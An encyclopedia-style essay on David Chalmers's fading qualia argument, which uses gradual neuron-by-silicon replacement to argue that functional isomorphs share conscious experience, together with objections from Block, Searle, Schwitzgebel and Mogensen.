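# The Fading Qualia Argument for Organizational Invariance

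## The principle the argument defends

The fading qualia argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about which physical systems can have conscious experience. In it, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts that do the same work. The conclusion is that the person's experience would survive the change. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) and restated it at greater length in *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

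Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts. A system has qualia if there is something it is like to be that system. Theorists widely agree that experience depends in some lawful way on the physical world, but they disagree about which physical properties matter. Some have proposed the brain's biochemistry, and others its quantum properties. Chalmers argues for the brain's functional organization.

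### Functional organization

A functional organization is a pattern of cause and effect among parts, regardless of what the parts are made of. Chalmers specifies one by giving the number of parts, the states each part can take, and the rules that relate those states to one another and to inputs and outputs. The rules state how each part's next state depends on the present states of all the parts and on any input, and how the outputs depend on the states of the parts.

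A very small case makes this concrete. Take a network of three units, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off. Time runs in steps, and at each step something may or may not touch the network. The rules are these:

- A is on at the next step if there is a touch now.
- B is on at the next step if A is on now.
- C is on at the next step if A and B are both on now.
- The network sends out a signal at the next step if C is on now.

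In the table below, 1 means on, 0 means off, and the digits stand for A, B and C in that order.

| State now | Next state without a touch | Next state with a touch | Signal at next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 100 | no |
| 001 | 000 | 100 | yes |
| 010 | 000 | 100 | no |
| 011 | 000 | 100 | yes |
| 100 | 010 | 110 | no |
| 101 | 010 | 110 | yes |
| 110 | 011 | 111 | no |
| 111 | 011 | 111 | yes |

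If the network starts with every unit off, it signals only after touches at two successive steps.

Living cells could realize this table. A would be a sensory cell that fires under pressure, B a cell that A excites, and C a cell with a high threshold that fires only when A and B excite it together. "On" would mean firing, and the signal would be the twitch of a muscle fibre. Three circuits on a chip could realize the same table. "On" would then mean a high voltage, a pressure sensor would feed A, and a small motor would replace the muscle fibre. The two devices share the number of units, the states of each unit, and all sixteen transitions. They differ in chemistry, size, and what carries an effect from one unit to the next.

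The table includes states the network may never enter. C never comes on without B, so a network that starts with every unit off will never enter the states 001 and 101. The rows for those states are still part of the organization, because they specify what would happen if the network were in them. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, insists that a system's organization at a given moment depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs or in other states.

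In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) requires that each state reliably cause the next, including the states that never come up. Without that requirement the notion would be close to empty, since with enough ingenuity one can pair the successive states of almost any object with those of almost any program. Even with three units, there are sixteen transitions, each leading to one of eight states, so transitions picked at random would match the table about once in 280 trillion tries. For a system of a billion parts with ten states each, Chalmers counts ten to the power of a billion transitions, each with the same number of possible outcomes. He uses this figure against critics who suggest that the economy of Bolivia, or the contents of a pail, might take on the organization of a brain by chance.

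### Grain and corresponding states

Any system has many functional organizations, depending on how finely we divide it. Suppose we describe the small network only by how many of its units are on. The states 110 and 011 then both count as "two on", but 011 leads to a signal and 110 does not, so we can't tell from the count what the network will do next. Describing a brain only as two interacting hemispheres is too coarse in the same way, because a simple gadget could share that organization and behave nothing like a person.

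Chalmers therefore requires a grain of organization fine enough to fix all of a system's behavioural dispositions, meaning how it would act in any circumstances. For brains, he works at the level of neurons, but allows that a coarser level might be enough or that a finer one might be necessary. A theorist who believes that experience depends on details too fine to affect behaviour will reject the principle before the thought experiment begins.

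Chalmers counts two systems as functional isomorphs if they share a table and are in corresponding states at the time in question. The second condition is needed because systems with the same table can behave differently. If one copy of the network starts with every unit off and another starts in state 110, and neither receives input, the second signals two steps later and the first never does. Chalmers gives the example of a sleeping twin, whose brain might have the same organization as his own in a loose sense but who plainly does not share his experiences.

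### Organizational invariance

The principle of organizational invariance holds that if a system has conscious experience, every functional isomorph of that system has qualitatively identical experience, meaning experience that is alike in every felt respect. For example, if Dave, an ordinary human, sees bright red and has a throbbing headache, then Robot, his all-silicon functional isomorph, sees the same red and has the same headache. Under the principle, the material makes no difference, and Chalmers is willing to extend the claim to systems made of beer cans and ping-pong balls.

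Two kinds of cases would refute the principle: absent qualia, where a functional isomorph of a conscious system has no experience at all, and inverted qualia, where it has a different kind of experience, such as blue where the original has red. The fading qualia argument deals with absent qualia.

The claim is strong because most properties are not fixed by the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts alone. Chalmers observes that an aircraft on the ground can keep the same causal pattern among its parts without flying. If we replaced the digestive organs with pieces of metal that preserved their causal pattern, the metal would not break down food, so there would be no digestion. Chalmers has to show that experience, unlike digestion, is fixed by the causal pattern.

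Chalmers does not have to show that anyone could build Robot. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is conditional. It concerns what functional isomorphs would experience if the laws of nature allow them to exist. Perhaps only neurons and their supporting cells can do what neurons do. The principle would then be true of silicon brains only because there could be none.

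### Which kind of possibility is at issue

Philosophers distinguish several senses in which something might be possible, and much of the disagreement over absent qualia disappears once we separate them.

A situation is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is metaphysically possible if things could really have been that way, given what the things in question are. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H2O. On their view, a world with water but no H2O is metaphysically impossible, even though we can describe it without contradiction. A situation is nomologically possible if the actual laws of nature permit it. Chalmers illustrates the difference between logical and nomological possibility with a plate released in a vacuum on the surface of a planet. We can describe the plate flying upward without contradiction, but the laws of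 nature forbid it.

Organizational invariance is a claim about the actual laws of nature, so only the nomological possibility of absent qualia would count against it. Chalmers concedes that absent qualia are at least intelligible, and that one might argue from there to their logical and perhaps their metaphysical possibility. He does not think this threatens the principle, because a world without relativity is also intelligible, and that does not falsify Einstein's theory.

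Because of this distinction, some well-known opponents do not directly contradict the principle. Block argued against the thesis that a mental state such as pain is identical to a functional state. A metaphysically possible counterexample is enough to refute such an identity, and Block writes that "metaphysical possibility is all my argument requires". His argument could therefore refute that thesis without refuting organizational invariance. But Block also described a version of his case that the laws of nature might allow, and that version does bear on the principle.

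### The stand-off over absent qualia

Block begins with a body that looks human from the outside. Inside its head is a crowd of little men, a bank of lights wired to the sense organs and a set of buttons wired to the motor nerves. A card on the wall shows the system's current state. Each man has one job. For example, when the card reads G and a certain light comes on, one man presses a certain button and changes the card to M. Together the men carry out a table that describes a particular person.

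Block replaces the little men with the people of China, then about a billion, in a version with a better chance of being nomologically possible. Each citizen carries a two-way radio, satellites display the system's current state, and the nation operates an artificial body for an hour. Block thinks there is at least a prima facie doubt that it is like anything to be this system. If there is nothing it is like to be the system, functional organization does not suffice for experience.

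*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports an early reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland. They argued that an adequate table for a human mind would need at least ten to the power of thirty million little men, a crowd so unimaginably large that we cannot judge it by our intuitions about China. The number is so large because Block assigns one man to each entry in the table. His plan would need sixteen men for the three-unit network, while assigning one person to each unit would need three. Chalmers assigns one person to each neuron, with radio links for synapses. That version would need only ten to a hundred times the population of China, so the Churchlands' reply does not apply to it.

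The other famous case comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines a man working the valves of a system of water pipes in which every connection corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker. The system gives correct answers to questions in Chinese, but in Searle's judgment neither the man nor the pipes understand any Chinese. Searle was writing about understanding and, more broadly, intentionality (the way mental states are about things), so the example needs some adapting before it applies to qualia. Later writers have adapted it easily because Searle's reason for his verdict is that water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff".

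That remark points to the biological view, which holds that consciousness depends on living or neural material and not only on functional organization. Searle compares the mind to lactation and photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. He allows that some chemistry other than that of neurons might have the same causal powers, and he regards that as an empirical question. Mogensen sketches a stricter version, in which consciousness is a particular organization of neural tissue, just as water is liquid H2O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid.

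Chalmers repeats a reply from earlier writers that a nation of people linked by radio does seem an incredible place to find experiences, but so does a mass of neurons, which has them. He suggests that if the population were sped up a million times and shrunk to the size of a head, it would look much like a brain with tiny people in place of neurons. It is hard to say why neurons should be any better at producing experience.

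Block had already considered this objection, asking whether "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" is any more likely to have qualia than a group of little men. He answered that we can set the doubt aside for brains because we know that we have brains and that we have qualia, but we know nothing comparable about the nation. Chalmers accepts this difference and agrees that it leaves the issue open. His reply still weakens the intuition that the nation lacks qualia, since the brain is the one case where we can check this sort of intuition, and there it is wrong. The intuition is therefore weak evidence against the nation's being conscious, but this gives us no reason to think that the nation is conscious.

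Chalmers also argues from simplicity. We could propose a law on which the right organization produces experience only in living tissue, but we could equally propose one on which it does so only in Australians, or only within a hundred million miles of a star. He thinks the biological condition is as arbitrary as the others and explains nothing. He admits that this argument is somewhat tentative. The obvious reply for a defender of the biological view is that chemistry is not an arbitrary addition to an account of lactation. It would be arbitrary in an account of experience only if organization alone can determine experience, which is what the two sides disagree about.

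Chalmers therefore asks what would have to be true of the systems that lie between a brain and its silicon isomorph, instead of asking readers to judge strange systems in isolation. Pylyshyn, Savitt, Cuda and Searle had all discussed neural replacement before him. He offers his version as a plausibility argument, not a proof, and notes that nobody in this field can even disprove that there is only one conscious being. An opponent can still believe in absent qualia, but Chalmers thinks the belief is harder to defend than its holders have supposed.

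## The argument, step by step

Chalmers begins by assuming what he wants to refute, that absent qualia are nomologically possible. He supposes that Robot, a functional isomorph of a brain, lacks experience because it is made of silicon chips, though another difference in material would work equally well. He then constructs a series of systems between the brain and Robot by replacing one neuron at a time.

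### The replacement series

The first system after Dave has one silicon chip in place of one neuron. The chip's neighbours are still living cells, so it needs transducers, which turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and effectors, which turn the chip's result back into electrical and chemical signals. The chip only has to produce the output that the neuron would have produced. It might do this by simulating the processes in a neuron, or by looking up the right output for each input in a table.

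In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons. The two chips don't need to exchange chemicals with each other, so Chalmers replaces the transducers and effectors between them with a copy of the corresponding connection in Robot. In each later system, chips replace more neurons in the same way, and transducers remain only where silicon meets living tissue. The last system has no neurons, and biochemistry plays no essential role in it. If glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, turn out to play a part in the organization, chips replace them too. Every system in the series controls a body and receives signals from its senses.

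Because neighbouring neurons are replaced together, the chemical links between them disappear as the block of chips grows, and the last system is essentially a copy of Robot. If every chip kept its own transducers, the chips in the last system would still pass chemicals to one another, and a critic who thinks the brain's chemistry matters could deny that the system was Robot.

Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, numbers the systems from Entity 0, the original human, to Entity N, Robot, with each differing from the next by one neuron. We can think of them as stages in one patient's surgery or as separate systems side by side, all in corresponding states at the same moment. No system has to remember its earlier experience, because the argument concerns whether each is right about the experience it is having now. Chalmers remarks that the isomorphism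 need only last a few seconds.

### Dave, Joe and Robot at the basketball game

Chalmers sets the example at a basketball game. Dave sits among shouting fans in brightly coloured clothes, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. He can smell junk food and has a throbbing headache. Robot is in the same situation, receives the same inputs and behaves the same way. It exclaims over the uniforms and complains about its head, but by assumption it experiences nothing.

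Joe is about halfway along the series, where experience has weakened a good deal but has not gone. Chalmers suggests several possibilities for Joe's experience, such as colours that are very faint or have darkened almost to black. He settles on a Joe who sees pale pink where Dave sees bright red, hears a distant rumble where Dave hears a roar, and feels a slight twinge where Dave has a headache. Joe has the same organization as Dave, so he says whatever Dave says. He exclaims over the vivid colours and may complain about the noise. He also claims to see many subtly different shades of red, although many of them look the same to him.

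The lost shades matter because someone might try to excuse the rest of Joe's error. Perhaps when Joe says "red experience", he refers to the pink experiences that red objects give him, and so he is right to say he is having one. Chalmers allows in a note that this might explain away part of the mistake, but it would not explain why Joe judges that two shades look different to him when they look alike, whatever his colour words refer to.

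Schwitzgebel doubts that pink is a good model of fading, since an experience of pink differs in content from an experience of red but is no less an experience. He also thinks it is difficult or impossible to imagine what borderline experience would be like. He does not pursue the point against Chalmers, whose argument requires only that Joe's experience fall far short of what Joe reports.

### The six steps

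The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Robot, a functional isomorph of Dave, has no experience. (Chalmers assumes this in order to refute it.)
2. A series of functional isomorphs links Dave to Robot, with a tiny difference in material between neighbours.
3. Since Dave has rich experience and Robot has none, experience either disappears at a single step in the series or fades gradually.
4. It is very implausible that experience disappears at a single step.
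5. If experience fades gradually, the series contains a subject, Joe, who is conscious and rational but systematically wrong about his own experience.
6. It is very implausible that there could be such a subject.

Premise 1 is therefore probably false, and Robot is conscious.

*Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (2018), a course handout by the philosopher Jeff Speaks, gives a much shorter version with two premises: (1) if absent qualia are empirically possible, then so are fading qualia, and (2) fading qualia are not empirically possible. The first premise is only as strong as the arguments for the series and against a sudden loss, since without both, absent qualia would not lead to fading qualia. Splitting the argument into six steps lets us see which step an objection affects.

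Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists three things that might happen to consciousness during gradual replacement: it might vanish suddenly at some threshold, fade away, or persist throughout. Premise 1 rules out the third, because consciousness cannot have persisted if Robot has no experience. Chalmers argues that the other two are implausible and concludes that experience persists after all.

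**Premise 2** provides the intermediate systems. The steps must be small, because if Dave and Robot were the only systems, they would differ completely in material, and a complete loss of experience would not be surprising. The organization must also stay the same, because this keeps Joe's judgments the same as Dave's. Identical behaviour would not be enough, because, as Chalmers points out, a perfect actor need not share the judgments of the person he is imitating.

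An opponent could accept that brains and silicon isomorphs are both possible but deny that the mixed systems are, because there might be no room beside each chip for transducers and a store of chemicals. Chalmers replies that a few seconds' supply of chemicals is enough, and that we could imagine the whole system enlarged. He adds that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for those pairs. This last reply is less secure than the other two. If gradual replacement were possible only between one kind of living tissue and another, a defender of the biological view could accept the principle for living tissue, reject it for silicon, and see nothing arbitrary in the difference.

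Searle suggested that the series could also break down if the patient slowly became paralysed as silicon replaced his neurons. Chalmers answers that a paralysed patient no longer has the original organization, so the principle does not apply to him. This reply protects the principle, but an argument that uses silicon still needs silicon systems that keep working.

**Premise 3** is meant to cover every way experience could be absent at the end of the series. If there were another way, an opponent could use it to avoid the rest of the argument. Mogensen thinks there is one, because it may be indeterminate whether the systems in the middle are conscious.

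The argument needs **Premise 4** because if qualia vanished suddenly, no conscious being would be mistaken about its own experience. Chalmers rejects this possibility mainly because it would require a jump in the laws of nature unlike any that we know of.

**Premise 5** connects fading with error. It depends on the claim that Joe forms no new beliefs about his experience, which Chalmers infers from Joe's having the same organization as Dave. Without that claim, Joe might know that his experience had faded but be unable to say so. The premise is also why Chalmers needs Joe as well as Robot. Robot's reports are false too, but Chalmers concedes that such extensive error might be reasonable in a system with no experience, since "in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong". That concession doesn't apply to Joe, because he is conscious.

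**Premise 6** makes Joe's error a reason to reject the assumption about Robot. Without it, an opponent could accept the other steps and conclude that some people in the series are very mistaken about their experience. The premise also has to apply to subjects made of any material. The philosophy blog Vacchablogga contrasts it with a weaker principle, on which no rational, unimpaired being is systematically out of touch with its experience if it is, and always has been, made of the same material as humans. Joe is half silicon, so someone who accepts only the weaker principle can trust ordinary people about their experience and still believe that Joe is mistaken about his.

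### An example with 100 stages

Suppose we pick out 100 equally spaced stages after Dave, with another one per cent of the neurons replaced at each stage. Dave is at stage 0 and Robot is at stage 100. We score the vividness of Dave's experience at 100 and of Robot's at 0. Every system in the series reports a vividness of 100, because it says what Dave says. A conscious subject's error is the difference between the vividness it reports and the vividness it has.

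The table compares two ways of getting from Dave to Robot. In one, vividness falls by one point per stage. In the other, experience stays at full strength up to stage 59 and stops at stage 60.

| Stage | Reported vividness | Vividness if it fades | Error if it fades | Vividness if it stops at 60 | Error if it stops at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
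| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 59 | 100 | 41 | 59 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 | no subject |
| 75 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 0 | no subject |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 0 | no subject |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | no subject | 0 | no subject |

If experience fades, all 99 systems between Dave and Robot are conscious subjects who are wrong to some degree about their own experience, and Joe, at stage 50, is wrong by 50 points. If experience stops at stage 60, no conscious subject is ever wrong, because the systems before stage 60 report their experience correctly and the rest make false reports but have no experience.

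Chalmers needs separate arguments against sudden loss and fading, because an opponent who believes in sudden loss can agree that no rational, conscious subject could be as mistaken as Joe, and an opponent who believes in fading can agree that nature contains no sudden jumps. With 100 billion neurons in the brain and a billion replaced at each stage, a steady fade removes only a billionth of a point of vividness per neuron. If experience instead stops outright between stages 59 and 60, replacing a single neuron removes all 100 points.

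Combining a gradual fade with a sudden drop does not avoid the difficulty. Suppose vividness falls from 100 by half a point per stage, reaches 70.5 at stage 59, and drops to zero at stage 60. The subject at stage 59 overestimates its vividness by 29.5 points, and the next stage brings a drop of 70.5 points. Wherever the drop comes, the error is 100 minus the last conscious subject's vividness and the drop is equal to that vividness, so an opponent can make the error smaller only by making the drop larger.

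The calculation assumes that every stage has a definite level of vividness, which someone who thinks consciousness has vague boundaries would reject. It also puts all experience on a single scale, but Chalmers makes the same point about the distinctions between shades. Either they disappear gradually, in which case Joe is wrong about them, or they disappear all at once, which is another sudden loss.

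### Implausibility and contradiction

A reductio that ends in a contradiction shows that its assumption cannot be true. The fading qualia argument ends with a person like Joe, and Chalmers finds no contradiction in the description of him. In 1985, Cuda had made the stronger claim that the description of someone with such mistaken beliefs is senseless, because if it made sense, we could also make sense of the idea that we are mistaken in this way ourselves. Chalmers replies that we can make sense of that idea, but he thinks he can tell that it is false in his own case because he directly experiences bright red.

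If Joe is conceivable, the case against him has to rest on what we have reason to believe about the actual world. Chalmers compares the thought experiment to Schrödinger's cat, in which a cat is sealed in a box with a device that releases poison if a certain atom decays. Quantum mechanics can describe the atom as a combination of decayed and undecayed states, and extending that description to everything in the box gives a combination of a dead cat and a living one. Every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for the cat, and some accounts are easier to believe than others, although the story doesn't refute any interpretation. Chalmers thinks every theory of consciousness likewise has to account for the systems between Dave and Robot.

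Shanahan considers what integrated information theory implies about this case. The theory measures consciousness by Φ (phi), which depends on how far the parts of a physical system form a single causal whole. In the version that the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch defend, Φ falls as digital simulations replace more of the neurons, and it is negligible once they have replaced them all. The theory therefore implies that experience fades. Shanahan then supposes that the patient is an advocate of the theory. The patient would go on insisting that he was conscious, though his own theory would eventually imply that he was not. A supporter of the theory has to accept that people like Joe could exist, and the argument has force against that supporter only if premise 6 is more credible than the theory.

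The argument's force also depends on how confident someone was at the start that Robot has no experience. Given the series and the two options in premise 3, Robot can lack experience only if experience either fades or stops suddenly. Someone who gives each of these a 5 per cent chance can give at most a 10 per cent chance to Robot's having no experience. But someone who starts out 60 per cent confident that Robot has no experience can reason in the other direction, and put the chance that experience fades or stops suddenly at 60 per cent or more. Chalmers allows for this response. He writes that his opponents can "bite the bullet" and accept either Joe or a sudden loss, which he describes in his book as unattractive but "not obviously wrong".

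The argument is therefore most useful for undecided people. Schwitzgebel describes its intended audience as those who suspect that consciousness might require carbon or a particular biochemistry, and who wonder whether Robot only seems conscious. They need to find the premises believable before they have decided whether Robot is conscious. Chalmers cannot support premise 6 by saying that experience always matches functional organization, because that is what he is trying to prove. Schwitzgebel thinks this audience has no good reason to trust Joe's reports.

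### The heap objection

Some critics object that the argument is a sorites, or heap argument. The standard example starts with the claims that a million grains of sand make a heap and that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second claim repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The fading qualia argument looks suspiciously similar because it moves from a brain to a silicon chip one neuron at a time.

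Chalmers says the charge would succeed only if the argument went like this: a person is conscious, replacing one neuron in a conscious system always leaves it conscious, and therefore an all-silicon system is conscious. People still present the argument in this form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which argues against machine consciousness, describes it as a proof "through induction": one replacement is negligible and leaves consciousness the same, so we can repeat this until no neurons are left.

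Chalmers does not rely on the sorites premise that replacing one neuron always leaves a conscious system conscious. In the 100-stage example, a steady fade takes vividness from 1 at stage 99 to 0 at stage 100, so replacing one neuron somewhere between those stages turns a conscious system into an unconscious one. This is compatible with premise 4, which is directed at a large loss, from rich experience to none, whereas the loss here is tiny. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers does not assume the sorites premise, but suspects that he may be conceding the point only for the sake of argument. Elsewhere in the same book, Chalmers finds it odd that a system could become conscious by gaining a single element.

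Sorites arguments usually work by treating a continuum as if it were a sharp division between two kinds of thing. Chalmers accepts that there could be a continuum between full experience and none, but he rejects the intermediate cases because they would contain people like Joe. The heap argument has no corresponding step, since we have no reason to think that intermediate piles of sand are impossible, and we can make one.

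The difference affects which replies succeed. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* defends a form of idealism on which consciousness is fundamental and individual subjects must be living, self-maintaining organisms. It replies to the replacement argument that experience begins to fade as the neurons are replaced, while behaviour stays the same. This answers the inductive version well, because it denies that each replacement leaves consciousness unchanged. Against Chalmers's version, it only selects one of the two options in premise 3, and its defenders still have to explain how Joe could be so wrong about his own experience. The paper suggests that the patient's thoughts might come to feel mechanical or foreign to him, but a patient who noticed this would have beliefs that Dave lacks, and Chalmers denies that Joe could have any such beliefs.

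Chalmers grants that there are genuine sorites arguments close to his own, and cites one that Tienson published in 1987. His reply is also open to an objection from vagueness, because he allows experience to be fainter in the middle of the series but assumes that Joe definitely has some. Mogensen objects to that assumption.

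## Why the part-silicon subject could not notice the loss

People whose sight is failing usually notice. If Joe likewise noticed that his experience had dimmed, he would not be mistaken about it, and premise 5 would be false. Chalmers therefore has to show that Joe's judgments stay the same as Dave's while Joe's experience fades.

### From the same organization to the same judgments

Joe is a functional isomorph of Dave, so he says what Dave says, and no behavioural test could distinguish them. If we asked Joe to sort the uniforms by shade, offered him money for an honest report, or told him to look more carefully, he would respond exactly as Dave would.

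Joe might say what Dave says without judging what Dave judges, since people can say things they don't believe. Chalmers connects speech and judgment with a functional construal of judgment, the view that the functional roles of a system's internal states fix what it judges. Searle rejects this view in *Consciousness & the Philosophers* (1997) but gives a clear example of it. On a functionalist analysis, the belief that it is raining is whatever internal state results from seeing rain through the window and, together with a desire to stay dry, leads a person to carry an umbrella. Neurons firing or voltages in a computer could play that role equally well.

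We can treat Joe's judgment that a uniform looks bright red to him in the same way. It would be an internal state that arises when he attends to the uniform and leads him to exclaim about its colour, compare it with the yellow of other uniforms, and remember it later. Joe has a state with exactly this role because Dave has one. So on the functional construal, Joe judges that the uniform looks bright red to him, although he experiences pale pink.

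Chalmers also has an argument that does not need the full functional construal of belief. It relies on the weaker claim that a change in what someone believes must involve some change in his internal processes, even if his behaviour stays the same. Someone could accept this and still doubt that functional role is all there is to a belief.

### Searle's trapped subject

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), describes a patient who is going blind. Doctors put silicon chips into his visual cortex and, as his brain deteriorates, keep adding them until no neurons are left. In one version, the patient's experience shrinks while his behaviour stays normal. The doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees. He wants to cry out, "I can't see anything. I'm going totally blind." Instead he hears his own voice, which he can't control, saying that he sees a red object. This patient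 knows what is happening to his experience but can't say so.

Searle offers the story as a conceptual possibility, to show that a person's behaviour need not match their conscious experience. He keeps only the patient's outward behaviour the same, and supposes that the chips reproduce the input-output functions of the central nervous system as a whole. This leaves open what happens inside. For example, the chips might take control of the speech muscles and cut off the surviving neurons, which could then do whatever neurons do in someone who is panicking.

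Some real patients are in a similar position. Searle mentions people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, who are completely paralysed but fully conscious. In an exchange of letters, *Consciousness and the Philosophers* (Chalmers and Searle 1997), he argues that these patients have the same functional organization as unconscious people because they behave in the same way. Chalmers replies that much complex functioning goes on inside their heads that does not go on in unconscious people. He is right given his definition of functional organization, which includes internal states as well as behaviour. This internal activity also makes it easy to understand how a paralysed patient can want to cry out.

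Joe has no such extra activity. Each of his surviving neurons receives and sends the same signals it would in Dave. To apply Searle's story to Joe, we would have to suppose that he is horrified to find himself going blind while those neurons all behave as they would in a man enjoying a basketball game.

### No room for new beliefs

Chalmers replies that there is "simply no room" in Joe for beliefs that Dave lacks. If Joe came to believe that he was going blind, something in him would have to support that belief. His surviving neurons do what they do in Dave, where they support ordinary beliefs. The chips do what the missing neurons would have done, and Searle, who doubts that silicon has the causal powers of neurons, would hardly suggest that the chips support the new belief. The only other possibility is some interaction between neurons and silicon that never affects the processing, which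 Chalmers regards as magical.

Searle's patient gains a true and detailed belief about his own condition, along with amazement and a desire to call out. Removing half the neurons that support a belief might change, weaken or destroy that belief, but it would not explain what he gains. Someone who goes blind in the ordinary way concludes that he is blind because his visual system supplies less information and he fails to find things. Joe's visual system supplies as much information as Dave's, so nothing in his processing could lead him to the same conclusion.

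An opponent who still maintains that Joe knows about the loss has two options. One is to say that beliefs do not depend on functioning at all, so that Joe's thoughts could change completely without any change in his internal processes. Chalmers calls this a very strong form of dualism, in which cognition is separate from functioning, "like a disembodied mind". It goes well beyond his own dualism, which holds that experience is not physical but that the laws of nature tie it to functional organization.

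The other option is a law that makes the content of a belief depend on the material. The same pattern of activity would be the thought "pretty colors!" in neurons and "Alas!" in silicon. Chalmers calls such a rule arbitrary and capricious. A defender of the biological view already believes that material affects experience, so he might answer that it can affect thought too. Chalmers allows that a change of material might just plausibly turn a few experiences from red to blue, but he thinks that turning the thought "Nice basketball game" into the thought that one is trapped in a horror film would be a far bigger change.

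It is also hard to explain why the new beliefs would fit the facts. Joe would have to feel slightly worried when a tenth of his neurons had gone and desperate when nine tenths had gone, although no process in him tracks how much he has lost. A law that only weakened experience in silicon would not require this coordination. Believing in the trapped subject therefore requires more assumptions than believing in the biological view alone.

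Chalmers argues that if experience could vary independently of organization, it could change massively in ways the subject would never notice. In their exchange of letters, Searle objects that this begs the question, because "notice" here means only the noticing behaviour of a nonconscious functional organization. He and Chalmers disagree about whether conscious noticing always accompanies that behaviour. Chalmers answers that he argued for this match and did not assume it. His argument is that the alternative requires a bizarre law connecting physical states with the contents of beliefs.

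Chalmers's answer counts against the idea that Joe is a trapped subject, because it gives a reason to think that Joe does not consciously notice anything that Dave does not. But it does not show that Joe consciously judges everything that Dave judges. Joe might have no opinion about his experience, even though his internal states and speech are just what they would be if he had one.

### If belief requires consciousness

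Searle's own theory of the mind makes this possibility worth considering. In his book, Searle distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, which real mental states have, from as-if intentionality, which we attribute as a figure of speech. For example, a person who has had nothing to drink is literally thirsty, while an unwatered lawn is thirsty only in the sense that we would be thirsty in its condition. In his review, Searle adds that only systems capable of consciousness can have any psychology.

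If Robot has no experience and no capacity for it, then on this view it has no beliefs, and its complaint about a headache expresses only an as-if judgment, like the desire we attribute to a lawn when we call it thirsty. Joe is conscious, so he can have beliefs, but that does not settle which of his internal states are beliefs. Suppose the state that makes him say "bright red" is only an as-if judgment, because so much of it is now silicon. Then Joe has no false belief about his experience, and premise 5 is false as it stands.

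The opponent would still have to accept a strange subject, a Joe who sees pale pink, attends to it closely, and cannot form any belief about how it looks to him. Chalmers holds that a conscious being with the right concepts is "at least capable of forming reasonable judgments" about its experiences, and this Joe would not be. But having no belief is a milder failing than being wrong about almost everything, so this opponent has less to explain.

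In his online reply to Searle, Chalmers distinguishes two senses of many mental terms. Perception in the strong sense must be conscious, while the weak sense depends only on how a state functions and so includes subliminal perception. In the weak sense of "judge", Joe certainly judges that he sees bright red, since his internal states function as Dave's do. The question is then whether a conflict between someone's experience and his weak judgments is as hard to believe as a conflict between his experience and what he consciously thinks.

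### Beliefs that contain the experience

Chalmers's later work raises a further problem for the claim that Joe and Dave judge alike. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), he argues that an experience can be part of what gives a belief its content. He uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a neuroscientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has never experienced colour. When she first sees a red tomato, she attends to her experience and forms a concept of what it is like.

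Chalmers then imagines Inverted Mary, who is physically and functionally the same as Mary but experiences red things the way Mary would experience green ones. She forms a different concept from Mary's, so the two believe different things about what tomatoes look like to them, even though their functional organization is the same. The case only has to be conceivable, because Chalmers is arguing that we cannot analyse these beliefs in purely functional terms.

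Chalmers suggests that when a person forms a concept by attending to an experience, the quality of that experience supplies the concept's content. Suppose Mary thinks of her present experience "it is like this", where "this" expresses a concept she formed in this way from that same experience. Her thought cannot be false, because the quality she is describing also supplies the content of her description. If the quality changed, the content would change with it. Chalmers calls such a thought a direct phenomenal belief.

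Most beliefs about experience are not of this kind. When people think "I am in pain" or "I am having a red experience", they usually apply a concept they already had. Chalmers says these beliefs can almost certainly be wrong. For example, someone who expects to be burnt might briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one.

Chalmers developed this account to explain how we know our own experiences, and applying it to Joe takes some inference. Vacchablogga argues in a footnote that if experiences help make up judgments, functional organization fixes all of Joe's judgments only if it also fixes his experience. A defender of the fading qualia argument cannot assume that it does. We therefore can't infer that Joe shares all of Dave's beliefs, and have to consider their beliefs separately.

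| Joe's thought | How the 2003 account would treat it | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| "It is like this" | Pale pink fills the slot that bright red fills in Dave | Yes |
| "My experience is vivid" | Joe applies a concept that he had already | No, if the concept means what it means for Dave |
| "These two shades look different" | Joe compares two experiences that are alike | No |

When Joe thinks "it is like this", he is thinking about pale pink, so his thought is true but differs from Dave's. It is less clear whether Joe is right to believe that his experience is vivid. Chalmers suggests that the content of a stored concept of an experience may depend on faint experiences that occur in thought, and on dispositions to recognize the quality when it occurs. If these have faded in Joe too, his concept of vividness may now apply to fainter experiences than Dave's does, and his belief could be true.

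The belief about the two shades is harder to defend as true. Chalmers discusses a person who attends to two different colour qualities and mistakes them for the same one. The person's direct belief about each quality is true, but the belief that the qualities are the same is false. Joe makes the opposite mistake. He attends to two patches that look the same to him, has a true direct belief about each, and judges that they look different. The concept of difference does not contain a colour quality that could fade, so Joe presumably means the same thing by "different" as Dave does.

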